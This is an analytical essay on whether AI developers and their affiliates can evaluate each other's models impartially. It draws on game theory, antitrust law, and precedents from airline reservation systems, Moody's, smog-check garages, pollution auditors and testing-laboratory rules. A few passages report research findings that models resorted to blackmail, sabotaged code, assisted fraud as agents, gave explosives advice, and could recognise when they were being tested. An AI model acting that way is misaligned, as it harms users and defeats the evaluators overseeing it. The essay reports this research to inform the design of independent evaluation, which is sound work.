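This is negative when *g* is smaller than *δc*, and both companies then do better by staying quiet. If the finder gains 6 from publishing a fault in a rival's model and the rival loses 10, staying quiet is better once the chance of another round exceeds 60%. The loss may well be larger than the gain, since a customer who leaves OpenAI can go to Google instead of Anthropic. The companies also wouldn't have to discuss staying quiet, because each could see what the other had left out.

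If the companies expect no further exchange, *δ* is zero and publishing is always the better choice. Regular exchanges, which Zaremba and the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini both told Zeff they wanted, therefore increase the temptation to be lenient. An outside group could counter that temptation by receiving both companies' full lists of findings before either sees the other's draft.

The 2025 reports show no obvious leniency. Anthropic published GPT-4.1's advice on explosives, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to spare OpenAI. However, the most damaging findings concerned models that OpenAI was replacing, which made them easier for OpenAI to accept. Outsiders can't tell whether either company left out any findings.

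### Should competitors test each other?

Supporters of testing by competitors can argue that AI developers have the skill, resources and motive to find faults in advanced models.

Rival developers clearly have the skill to evaluate each other's models. Anthropic wrote that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone", and OpenAI agreed that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behavior, went beyond what it usually prioritized. But a developer knows its own models best, and Anthropic's difficulties with OpenAI's API show how that can distort a comparison. Outside groups have the skill too. Apollo Research helped design OpenAI's scheming tests, and OpenAI gave outside evaluators secure access to early versions of GPT-5.

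The resources also exist, but a company has to choose to use them to test a rival's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic as expecting closely coordinated efforts of this kind to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio". The most valuable resource is a version of the model with relaxed safeguards, which a rival can't get without the consent of the company under test, whatever its budget.

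Motive is the weakest part of the argument. A competitor wants to find faults, but it also has reason to exaggerate them, and it may prefer to keep quiet about them if the companies test each other repeatedly. It has even less reason to publicize a fault that its own model shares. Anthropic did so anyway in 2025, when it reported that every model it tested, including its own, would sometimes resort to blackmail. That is encouraging, but one example doesn't show that companies will usually do the same.

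The argument also depends on readers being able to use what the competitor finds. They often can when it is a specific fault reported with the prompt and transcript, because others can try to reproduce it and the developer can reply. A finding that a rival's model is safe is much harder to check, since the tester may have looked in the wrong places or not looked very hard. So there is a good case for letting competitors search for faults in one another's models, but not for letting them certify those models as safe.

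### Competition law

Competition law applies to an agreement to test each other's models because the companies are competitors. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright but usually weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh both for joint research ventures that qualify. If the partners notify the authorities, the Act also limits the damages they might owe to actual losses, rather than triple that amount.

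Testing a model that is already on sale and publishing the results should raise little concern, because it gives buyers more information. But engineers who discuss tests could reveal release dates or what unreleased models can do. The companies might also agree on how much safety is enough, and then stop competing to provide more.

Carmakers have used legal technical meetings to limit competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had used meetings about diesel exhaust-cleaning technology to avoid competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

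Good intentions about safety aren't necessarily a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that a restraint can't be justified by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable. Two AI developers that agreed to delay a dangerous model after testing it might face the same objection, even if the delay was wise. An agreement to keep quiet about each other's faults would be even harder to defend. The developers would be much safer legally if each published its findings and then decided independently what to do about its own models.

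### Testing since 2025

Anthropic researchers have continued to work with people from other organizations to study misbehavior in AI models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. It updates a 2025 report that covered models from across the AI industry, including Claude. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic and one works at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

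Anthropic also released its testing program Petri as open-source software later in 2025. UK AISI has adapted it into a more realistic version that simulates a coding agent inside an AI company, to make it harder for models to recognize a test. An outside body that changes and reruns a developer's tool in this way can find biases that the developer missed.

OpenAI has since publicly recommended that evaluators compare systems in a shared harness, or in a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. This would have helped with the harness problem of 2025. OpenAI's example of a suitable harness for coding agents is its own Codex CLI. Codex is open source, so others can inspect it, but GPT models have done better in it than in a plain command-line harness. A rival would have good reason to ask for a second harness, one that OpenAI doesn't own.

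With public tools, anyone can repeat a test without the developer's cooperation, unless the test requires relaxed safeguards. This removes the temptation for a company to go easy on a rival's model in return for the same treatment.

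## What happened in other industries where the rater had a stake

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was a single case, and both companies knew that outsiders would read the results closely. Airlines, rating agencies and garages have spent much longer judging products in which they have a stake, usually with less outside scrutiny. Regulators and economists have measured some of the resulting bias, and in a few cases have seen what happened when the rules changed.

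### Airline reservation systems

The closest parallel to a cloud company that ranks its rivals' models is an airline that ran a reservation system. In 1976 American Airlines and United Airlines began installing terminals in travel agents' offices for looking up flights and booking seats. American's system was called Sabre and United's Apollo. Both systems listed competitors' flights, because no airline flew everywhere and few agents had more than one system. Each airline therefore sold its rivals' flights alongside its own and decided the order in which agents saw them. The two airlines had earlier pulled out of an industry committee discussing a joint system, according to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990).

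By 1985, agencies using Sabre accounted for 43% of US travel agency revenue, and those using Apollo for 27%. These figures come from a federal appeals court decision, *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (7th Cir. 1985), which also explains how an airline could bias the display. Suppose a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, it treats Frontier's flight as 30 minutes from the requested time and United's as 25, so it lists United's first.

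The screen still showed the true departure times, so an alert agent could see that Frontier's flight was closer to noon. But the screen held only eight flights, so such penalties could push a better flight onto the next screen, which the agent might never open.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, 2014) quotes Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telling Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating Sabre, the airline's reservation system. American had paid for the system and saw the extra sales as its return. An AI company could make the same argument about a benchmark or model catalog it built, but customers would then have no reason to treat the ranking as neutral advice.

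### What the bias was worth

Travel agents made over 90% of bookings from the first screen, according to an estimate that *Appropriability and the Indirect Value of CRS Ownership in the Airline Industry* (Duliba, Kauffman and Lucas, 1996) repeats without giving a source. The figure shows why airlines fought over the first screen, but it doesn't measure bias, because the best flights would often have been there anyway.

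A 1983 analysis for United concluded that the airline earned 13% more from a travel agent who used Apollo, its reservation system, than from one who used another airline's system. According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, United later argued that only about half of the 13% was extra sales and that the rest was business it would have lost if the agent had used a competitor's system.

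United estimated its profit from the extra sales at just over $40 million for 1978 to 1984, assuming that 10% of the extra revenue became profit. That implies roughly $400 million in extra ticket sales. Consultants working for 11 competing airlines assumed that 40% became profit and that half the benefit would remain after new rules against bias. They estimated more than $500 million in profit for each of United and American from 1978 to 1990. Both estimates came from parties to the dispute, and GAO found too little evidence to choose between them.

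Some of the advantage didn't depend on the screen. Agents tended to favor the airline whose system they used, perhaps because they knew its staff and trusted its technology. Researchers call this the halo effect. Duliba and colleagues studied 72 routes over five years and ten airlines over twelve years, and found that airlines did better where more agents used their systems. This doesn't prove that the systems caused the success, because a strong airline could also place more terminals. Duliba and colleagues also cite a 1991 study by the economist Severin Borenstein that found no significant effect.

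### How the bias came back after the 1984 rules

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, issued rules that took effect in November 1984. They barred airlines from using a carrier's identity to rank flights in their reservation systems. A system's owner also had to charge all airlines the same booking fees, offer them, at a reasonable price, the marketing data it collected, and consider a minimum number of connecting airports when searching for routes. Sandvig adds that the Board required owners to disclose their ranking criteria.

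The rules reduced the owners' extra revenue, according to GAO, but several owners soon found other ways to favor their flights. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) describes what they did and how regulators responded:

| Practice | Airlines it helped | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking flights by airline | The system's owner | The 1984 rules banned it |
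| Biasing secondary displays, which the 1984 rules didn't cover | The system's owner | The owners agreed to stop, and a ban followed in 1992 |
| Limiting the connecting airports that other airlines could add | The system's owner | The 1992 rules banned it |
| Listing connections on one airline ahead of connections between two | Large airlines with hubs | From 1998, each system had to offer a display without this preference |
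| Ranking mainly by closeness to the requested departure time | Large airlines with hubs | From 1998, displays had to give weight to total travel time or put single-plane flights ahead of connections |

The last two practices applied the same formula to every airline. United and US Airways, Apollo's main American owners, carried many passengers on connecting flights through hubs. Alaska Airlines had no such network and offered more one-stop flights on a single plane. A formula based on departure time could list an Alaska flight from Seattle to Burbank well below connecting flights that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. Alaska estimated this would cost it $15 million a year.

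An owner could also protect itself by opposing a particular ranking formula. When American asked regulators to make other systems rely less on total travel time, its internal documents showed that ranking by travel time tended to push its own flights down the list.

Apollo belonged to several airlines by then, and they agreed to the display even though it helped some airlines more than others. Joint ownership didn't protect airlines outside the group. A benchmark run by several large AI developers could also fail to protect outside developers if its tasks or budgets suited large models.

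A later GAO report found that even with a neutral screen, agents might find it easier and more reliable to get information and book seats on the airline whose internal system hosted the reservation system. Sabre and Apollo said they were removing the differences, which they believed had little effect on bookings.

### How far the airline comparison holds

A cloud company that ranks models is in much the same position as United was. It hosts competitors' products, controls the order in which customers see them and collects information about their sales. It could decide how much weight to give quality, cost and speed, and might choose the mix that suits its own model. It would gain little from a rule that simply put its own models first, because customers would notice. A measure that favors its owner can still be useful, as departure time was to travelers and cost per task is to readers of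 Cursor's leaderboard.

The evidence was easier to check for airlines. Anyone could read a flight's departure and arrival times, so Alaska could point to a faster flight that Apollo had placed below a slower one. Nobody can look up a model's quality in the same way, so an AI company that complains about its rank has to show that another set of tasks or weights would be fairer, and its rival can reasonably disagree.

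AI developers also depend less on any one host. Most airlines had to appear in every major reservation system, and each travel agency usually relied on one, whereas Anthropic can sell Claude directly and through several clouds. Buyers can also consult several leaderboards, but the behavior of travel agents suggests they may not bother. In a 2001 survey that Sabre submitted to regulators, only 13% of agents with internet access often used it to check for lower fares. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), which cites the survey, says that agents were usually too short of time to search several screens.

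Some airlines and economists argued that competition would discipline a biased reservation system, because travelers would leave an agent who booked them on bad flights. The Department of Transportation replied that travelers would seldom learn that a better flight had existed, let alone that the agent's screen was to blame. A company that picks a model from a biased ranking has the same problem unless it tests the alternatives itself.

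### Moody's and its largest shareholders

Rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's became a separate public company in October 2000. From 2001 to 2010, its two large, stable shareholders were Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, which owned 16.4% on average, and the investment firm Davis Selected Advisors, which owned 6.9%. Both also had large holdings in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

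Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, tested whether Moody's was kinder to those companies. They couldn't simply look for high ratings, since Berkshire might invest in safe companies. Instead, they compared Moody's rating of each bond with the rating its main competitor, S&P, gave the same bond. They converted ratings to numbers, with a lower number for a better rating, and looked at how the gap differed for companies with ties to the shareholders:

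**extra favor = (S&P − Moody's, for related companies' bonds) − (S&P − Moody's, for other companies' bonds)**

Comparing the two agencies' ratings cancels out any quality that both can see, as in Awuni and colleagues' measure of same-family lift. A company counted as related if it had made up at least 0.25% of either shareholder's portfolio in each of the past four quarters.

The sample contained 9,550 new bonds. After the researchers controlled for differences between the companies and their bonds, Moody's rated the related bonds 0.467 notches higher relative to S&P. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A2 to A1, so this is as if Moody's had rated almost half of the related bonds one step too high. The gap was larger for Berkshire's companies than for Davis's, and it grew with the size and length of the shareholder's investment in the company.

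The researchers estimated that an extra notch from Moody's lowered a bond's interest rate by 0.26 percentage points, saving the issuer about $400,000 a year on an average bond. If the saving is proportional, an effect of 0.467 notches would save about $187,000 a year.

Moody's also took 71 days longer than S&P to downgrade related bonds when both agencies eventually made the same change, but the timing of upgrades did not differ significantly. A check of Moody's original ratings alone would have missed this delay. An AI evaluator could publish a favored company's good results immediately and its bad results months later.

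Kedia and colleagues tested whether Moody's gave these companies better ratings because it knew more about them, and found no sign that its higher ratings went with a lower expected risk of default. They also found no favorable treatment of the same companies before Moody's went public, when Berkshire and Davis had no stake in it as a separate company. That makes it less likely that Moody's had always favored the kind of company Berkshire buys.

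The published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017), reaches the same conclusion and finds that Moody's was also more favorable than Fitch, a third agency. It calls the evidence for a similar effect at S&P weak. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a later preprint, estimates what ratings Berkshire's companies would have received without the link and also finds that their actual ratings were too high. Moody's denied any influence, telling the Financial Times that its shareholders' investments had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions".

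None of these studies shows how the influence worked. Berkshire and Davis didn't need to ask for favors, because their large holdings were public. An analyst might have known what the company's biggest owners would prefer, or a borrower might have mentioned the connection.

### Owners and paying clients

The better-known conflict of interest in credit ratings is that the company issuing a bond pays for its rating. This affects S&P as well as Moody's, so comparing the two removes some of the conflict from the estimate, but perhaps not all. An earlier paper, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014), found that Moody's became more favorable to issuers in general, relative to S&P, after it went public, and that the effect was larger for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. If Berkshire's companies were also unusually valuable clients, part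 of the 0.467 notches could come from their fees.

Having investors pay for ratings instead of issuers would not change Berkshire's stake in Moody's. The US Federal Reserve had faced this kind of ownership problem before, when Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy the rating agency Duff and Phelps in 1984. It ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings if the deal went through, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

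The Moody's case most resembles Meta's stake in Scale AI. Meta owns 49% of Scale, about three times Berkshire's average share of Moody's, and Scale's rankings can include Meta's own models, whereas Moody's rated companies its owners only invested in. The Moody's result is therefore a good reason to examine Scale's rankings closely. It is less informative about Amazon and Google, which rate Anthropic and own part of it themselves, because in the Moody's case the rater's owners held the shares.

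Someone could apply the same method to Scale by comparing how Meta's models ranked on Scale's leaderboards and on outside ones, before and after June 2025, to see whether the difference had grown. The result would be much less certain than the one for Moody's, because Meta has released only a few models and the later ones differ from the earlier ones, while many of the borrowers Moody's rated issued bonds both before and after 2000. A bond rating also depends on an analyst's judgment, which leaves more room for favoritism than a coding test graded by a program.

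### Garages that inspect cars and repair them

California requires vehicles to pass an emissions inspection before their owners can register them. The state licensed private garages to do both the inspections and the repairs, so a garage could fail a clean car and charge for fixing it.

*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) used data on individual inspections and found that customers could generally give inspectors an incentive to help their cars pass. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that customers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A garage's failure rate among all its customers also affected demand for its services.

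Suppose half of the customers whose cars fail inspection come back next time, compared with 65% of those whose cars pass, and a returning customer is worth $200 in profit. Failing a car then costs the garage $30 in expected future profit (0.15 × $200). If a repair brings in $100 in profit and a quarter of customers whose cars fail have it done there, failing a car earns the garage $25 on average, so it does better by passing the car. It would do better by failing the car if the repair were profitable enough or the difference in return rates were small enough.

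State officials, who had no customers to keep, failed more than twice as many cars as private garages did, after allowing for differences in the cars' characteristics and condition.

Machine measurement doesn't rule out such leniency. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars that should now have been at risk of failing passed immediately, too soon for legitimate repairs to be the reason. The number of cars at each reading also dropped abruptly at the legal limit, where honest readings would normally show a smooth change. This evidence is consistent with inspectors using their discretion over how to run the test to help cars pass. AI evaluators have similar discretion, even when a program grades the answers.

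According to the Cato Institute, the US Environmental Protection Agency blamed the weakness of California's smog-check program on garages that both inspected and repaired cars, and called for the two jobs to be separated. Separation would remove the motive to invent faults, but a station that only inspects could still be too lenient because it wants customers to return.

Research from Chile supports this concern. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *A Case for Smog-Check Monopolies*, argue that competing inspectors have an incentive to misreport, particularly when drivers don't bear the cost of the pollution. They found that giving each local market to a single inspection company produced large, lasting cuts in emissions without worsening service. Companies could still compete for the right to serve the market.

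The garage comparison best fits cloud companies that host models. A cloud company that fails a popular model may lose sales of that model, so it has a reason to be lenient. A developer that sells a testing tool could also have the garage's other motive, since finding faults in a rival's model may help it sell a remedy. The comparison fits poorly for a developer that only competes with the company it tests, because it has no customer relationship to protect.

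The comparison also fits safety tests better than tests of ability. Drivers lose little if their dirty cars pass an emissions test, since most of the harm falls on other people. Similarly, if a developer wrongly passes a model that helps criminals, the people harmed may have had no part in choosing it. But a company that buys a coding model because of an inflated score suffers the consequences itself and may notice.

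### Casper and the review site

The mattress company Casper complained about biased reviews and later financed the purchase of one of the reviewers. In April 2016 it sued three review sites, including Sleepopolis, whose owner, Derek Hales, earned commissions from some competing mattress companies but not from Casper. Casper's *Amended Complaint* (2016) called reviewers' honesty and integrity essential. All three cases settled. Hales confirms in *Derek Hales History With Casper* that a company running a competing review site then bought Sleepopolis with a loan from Casper. According to GOOD, the site disclosed the connection, but its new and updated reviews were noticeably more favorable to Casper. Gizmodo reported that people in the industry wondered whether Casper would gain control of the site if the buyer defaulted. Nobody measured the change in the reviews, and the mattresses may have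 improved. Still, the case resembles OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, although Promptfoo's users can rerun its tests, which Sleepopolis's readers couldn't do with a reviewer's opinion.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that new incentives can make raters more honest comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

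Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, and randomly chose about half for a new system. The rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so factories could no longer shop for a lenient one.
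- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched those measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, much like the car emissions results that dropped off at the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to hear about violations.

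Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This matters for a company that defends its evaluations by citing the integrity of its staff.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Its auditors also had no factories of their own. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drew lots to decide who would test whom, and evaluators were paid centrally, no developer could choose a friendly evaluator, but every evaluator would still compete with the company it tested.

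Repeat measurements are the most useful part for AI. Suppose an evaluator misreports 5% of its results, and an outsider reruns the tests for 50 results chosen at random under the same conditions. If the outsider can recognize every false result, the chance of catching at least one is 92% (1 − 0.95^50). An evaluator that knows this has a good reason to report accurately. However, reruns wouldn't reveal a biased choice of tasks, because the outsider would repeat the same tasks.

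### Which remedies worked

Disclosure helps readers decide whom to trust, but it did little to prevent bias in these cases. Berkshire's stake in Moody's was public while Moody's favored its companies. Casper sued Hales even though he had disclosed his commissions in at least three places on Sleepopolis, according to *Casper Sleep, Inc. v. Hales* (2016). Casper later sued the mattress maker Nectar over a review site that Nectar owned. According to the law firm Finnegan, Casper argued that the site disclosed its ownership in an obscure place, but the court held that the disclosure was enough to avoid a false advertising claim.

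US rules require a site that sells several airlines' tickets and ranks flights partly by airline to put a notice at the top of every page of results. The rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the notice to state that the flights aren't in neutral order and that some airlines get preferential treatment. An AI company could put a similar notice beside its scores instead of in a footnote.

Rules on how flights were displayed curbed the practices they named, but airlines then found new ones, which regulators took more than a decade to address. Such rules are most useful when outsiders can easily detect a breach, as with a ban on ranking by company name. A general duty to choose fair criteria is harder to enforce. The Department of Transportation had doubted that there was a single best way to rank flights, and in 1997 it postponed a proposal to require that every display be based on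 consumers' preferences.

**Separating** a rater from its owner removes the owner's interest but may leave others. By 2003, American, United and the other US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems. The government let its last rules on display bias expire in July 2004, although it expected that the systems could still sell better positions to airlines. Priceline, an online ticket seller, had already agreed with Delta not to sell competitors' seats on flights to or from Atlanta, Delta's hub. If Meta sold its stake in Scale, Scale would no longer be partly owned by a competitor of the companies it ranks, but some of those companies would still be its clients. US rules for product-testing laboratories and the international inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020 address such ties in more detail.

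Random assignment of evaluators, combined with central payment and repeat measurements, has the strongest evidence. It also requires the most from outside the companies: someone with the authority to assign evaluators, money that doesn't come directly from the company being tested, and a pool of evaluators that don't sell their own models.

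## Deciding who counts as an independent evaluator

An evaluator that sells no model can still have a stake in the result. A developer may own part of it, control it through a board seat or a contract, or pay it for the test or for other work. The evaluator's staff may hold shares in the developer, have recently worked there, or be looking for a job there. The evaluator may also hope that a lenient report will get it invited back.

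An evaluator can also have any of these ties to a competitor of the company under test, and may then gain from a harsh report. Older product-testing rules deal with competitors more thoroughly than the new rules for AI evaluators do.

### The American rule for testing laboratories

Many US workplace safety standards require employers to use equipment that a recognized laboratory has tested and certified. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognizes these laboratories under 29 CFR 1910.7, which requires them to be "completely independent" of those employers and of "any manufacturers or vendors of equipment or materials being tested".

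OSHA (1995) explained that independence did not require a "rigid barrier" between laboratories and manufacturers. A laboratory may use a manufacturer's test data, as long as the organization that analyzes the evidence and makes the decision is financially independent of manufacturers, vendors and users.

A later directive, OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999), now in the agency's archive, gave more detail. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014), a decision about one laboratory, quotes its test. OSHA presumes that a laboratory is under improper pressure in cases such as these:

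- The laboratory has an organizational tie to a company that makes, sells or is a major user of products needing certification.
- Such a company, or one of its major owners, holds more than 2% of the laboratory.
- The laboratory gets significant financing from such a company or its major owners.
- Someone in a substantial position at the laboratory has a significant financial interest in such a company, or is one of its directors or key staff.

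The laboratory can try to rebut the presumption with "clear and convincing evidence", or OSHA can impose conditions. The test covers every company whose products need certification, even if the laboratory isn't currently testing them, so it also covers competitors. Meta's stake of about 49% in Scale AI would be more than 24 times the limit.

The 2014 decision about Curtis-Straus, a testing laboratory in Massachusetts, shows how hard the rule can be to apply. The inspection group Bureau Veritas bought the laboratory in 2005. The French investment company Wendel owned most of Bureau Veritas and had a large stake in Legrand, which makes electrical products. Curtis-Straus pointed to its "longstanding integrity" and said that Wendel did not manage its daily work. OSHA replied that a majority owner can change a company's policies, replace its leaders or sell it.

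Wendel had sold its last Legrand shares by mid-2013, but it still owned parts of other manufacturers. OSHA thought Wendel could press the laboratory, Curtis-Straus, to certify those companies' products or reject their competitors' products. In 2011 OSHA had proposed to end Curtis-Straus's recognition, partly because the agency could not keep track of everything Wendel owned. It relented after Curtis-Straus offered to pay an outside monitor to track Wendel's holdings. The monitor would also look for products from competitors of Wendel's companies. Curtis-Straus could no longer share board members with Wendel.

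OSHA reached this decision almost nine years after the purchase, and Curtis-Straus kept its recognition in the meantime. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times a year, so a regulator this slow would rule on an evaluator's independence long after the models it evaluated had been replaced.

OSHA had an easier case in 2001, when a laboratory's parent company bought a small manufacturer with one type of product. The agency barred the laboratory from testing products from that manufacturer or any other affiliate. A similar ban would do little to resolve Scale's conflict of interest. If Scale stopped ranking Meta's models, Meta would still benefit whenever Scale ranked competitors' models too low. If Scale stopped ranking the competitors' models as well, it would have hardly any leading models left to rank.

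### The international standard for inspectors

ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for organizations that inspect products, equipment and services. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, quotes the new edition. Inspectors that meet the stricter independence requirements are "Type A". All others are "Type non-A", which replaces the earlier Types B and C, as iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* explains.

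A Type A inspector may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the item it inspects "or similar competitive items". It may not be part of a company that does any of these things, or be linked to one through shared owners, board members or managers who could influence the result. Another clause covers any other means of influence, including contracts. Unlike OSHA's 2% test, the standard's test is whether the owner can affect the outcome, so a small stake with special rights could be worse than a larger one without them.

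OpenAI could not be a Type A inspector of Claude, because GPT is a similar competitive item. But the standard's ban on using such items, read literally, would also disqualify almost every AI evaluator. METR, for example, takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). An elevator inspector can easily avoid owning an elevator company's products, but a programmer who tests AI models would find it hard to work without using AI. An AI version of the standard would have to permit ordinary use and deal separately with products supplied free or at a discount.

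A Type non-A inspector can belong to a company that makes what it inspects. The company must adequately separate responsibility for inspection from its other work, and the same person normally can't both design and inspect the same item. The second condition doesn't quite fit tests of competitors' products, because an engineer who trains GPT and tests Claude is not designing and inspecting the same item. The engineer still has an obvious conflict of interest, which the general duty to separate the two kinds of work would have to cover.

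Both types of inspector must look continually for threats to their impartiality, including those from their staff's relationships. When they find one, they must eliminate or minimize it and be able to show how. This general duty is useful because nobody can list every possible conflict in advance. Inspectors also may not pay staff in a way that influences the results.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations that evaluate AI systems. One member, Transluce, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *Governance* also dates the Forum's main standard, AEF-1, to December 4, 2025. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore helped write the rules by which readers are supposed to judge them. This is common in a young profession, and it also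 explains why outsiders have read the rules so skeptically.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes AEF-1's condition on control: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company being tested, so the condition, read literally, would allow OpenAI to control an organization that tests Anthropic. Another part of AEF-1 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it, but Bak-Coleman points out that disclosure is weaker than a ban.

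Judging by the quoted wording, this criticism is correct, and the gap matters because AI developers compete closely. For comparison, Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations' rules for the experts who write treatment guidelines. Under those rules, a tie to a drug company counts if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

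The AI Evaluator Forum asks for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September about evaluators who work inside a developer with deep access to its systems. The Forum says these evaluators "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies", should have no other significant business with them and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. The letter refers to frontier AI companies in general, so it covers competitors as well as the company under test.

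The letter would therefore rule out Bak-Coleman's example of an evaluator controlled by a rival. But it doesn't specify how large a stake counts as ownership, so it is unclear whether a company with 5% of an evaluator "owns" it. The Forum could largely close the gap by adding the letter's sentence and an ownership percentage to AEF-1.

An earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argued that many of the Forum's members share personnel and donors with one another and with the AI industry. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a lot of work on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. People involved in the Forum responded to the article by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1.

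Funding from donors can bias an evaluator for or against the AI industry. A donor who fears AI may welcome an alarming report, while one who owns shares in a developer may prefer a reassuring one, and some donors both fear AI and own such shares. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies.

Some evaluators disclose more than that. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received no revenue from AI developers themselves and had done no paid evaluations. So when Transluce tests an OpenAI model, its donors from Anthropic matter more than its donors from OpenAI. If the policy covered only the company being tested,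 readers would not learn about the 32%.

### What Brussels and Washington ask for

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks. One of its exceptions is for a company that has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence these evaluators need. A strict definition of a qualified independent evaluator is risky because the more people it disqualifies, the more easily a company can use the exception by saying it found nobody suitable.

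In the United States, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. As Anthropic summarizes it, they pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31.

A company with less than a month to choose an auditor needs a working definition of "independent". Anthropic has published one for its own evaluators, who shouldn't hold shares in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. The condition on shares doesn't cover an evaluator that is partly owned by one of the developer's competitors.

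Anthropic's evaluators include METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Under the Forum's letter, Accenture would be ineligible if that business is "significant". Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so the partnership may be a small part of its business but still matter a great deal to the people who run the partnership. A sensible rule would apply the test to the unit that does the evaluation as well as to the whole firm.

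Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google, Amazon and Nvidia invested in Hugging Face in 2023. Google and Amazon both compete with Anthropic and own part of it, so even a reader who knew the size of their stakes would struggle to tell which evaluation result they'd prefer.

### When a rival owns part of the evaluator

In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the shares.

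OpenAI evidently accepted the arrangement, but that doesn't show that Goodfire's findings are independent. Investors in private companies often have a right to information about the business, so OpenAI needs to know that its secrets won't reach Anthropic, and it can protect itself through a contract. Readers of the findings haven't seen the contract, so they don't know whether Anthropic could make the findings harsher.

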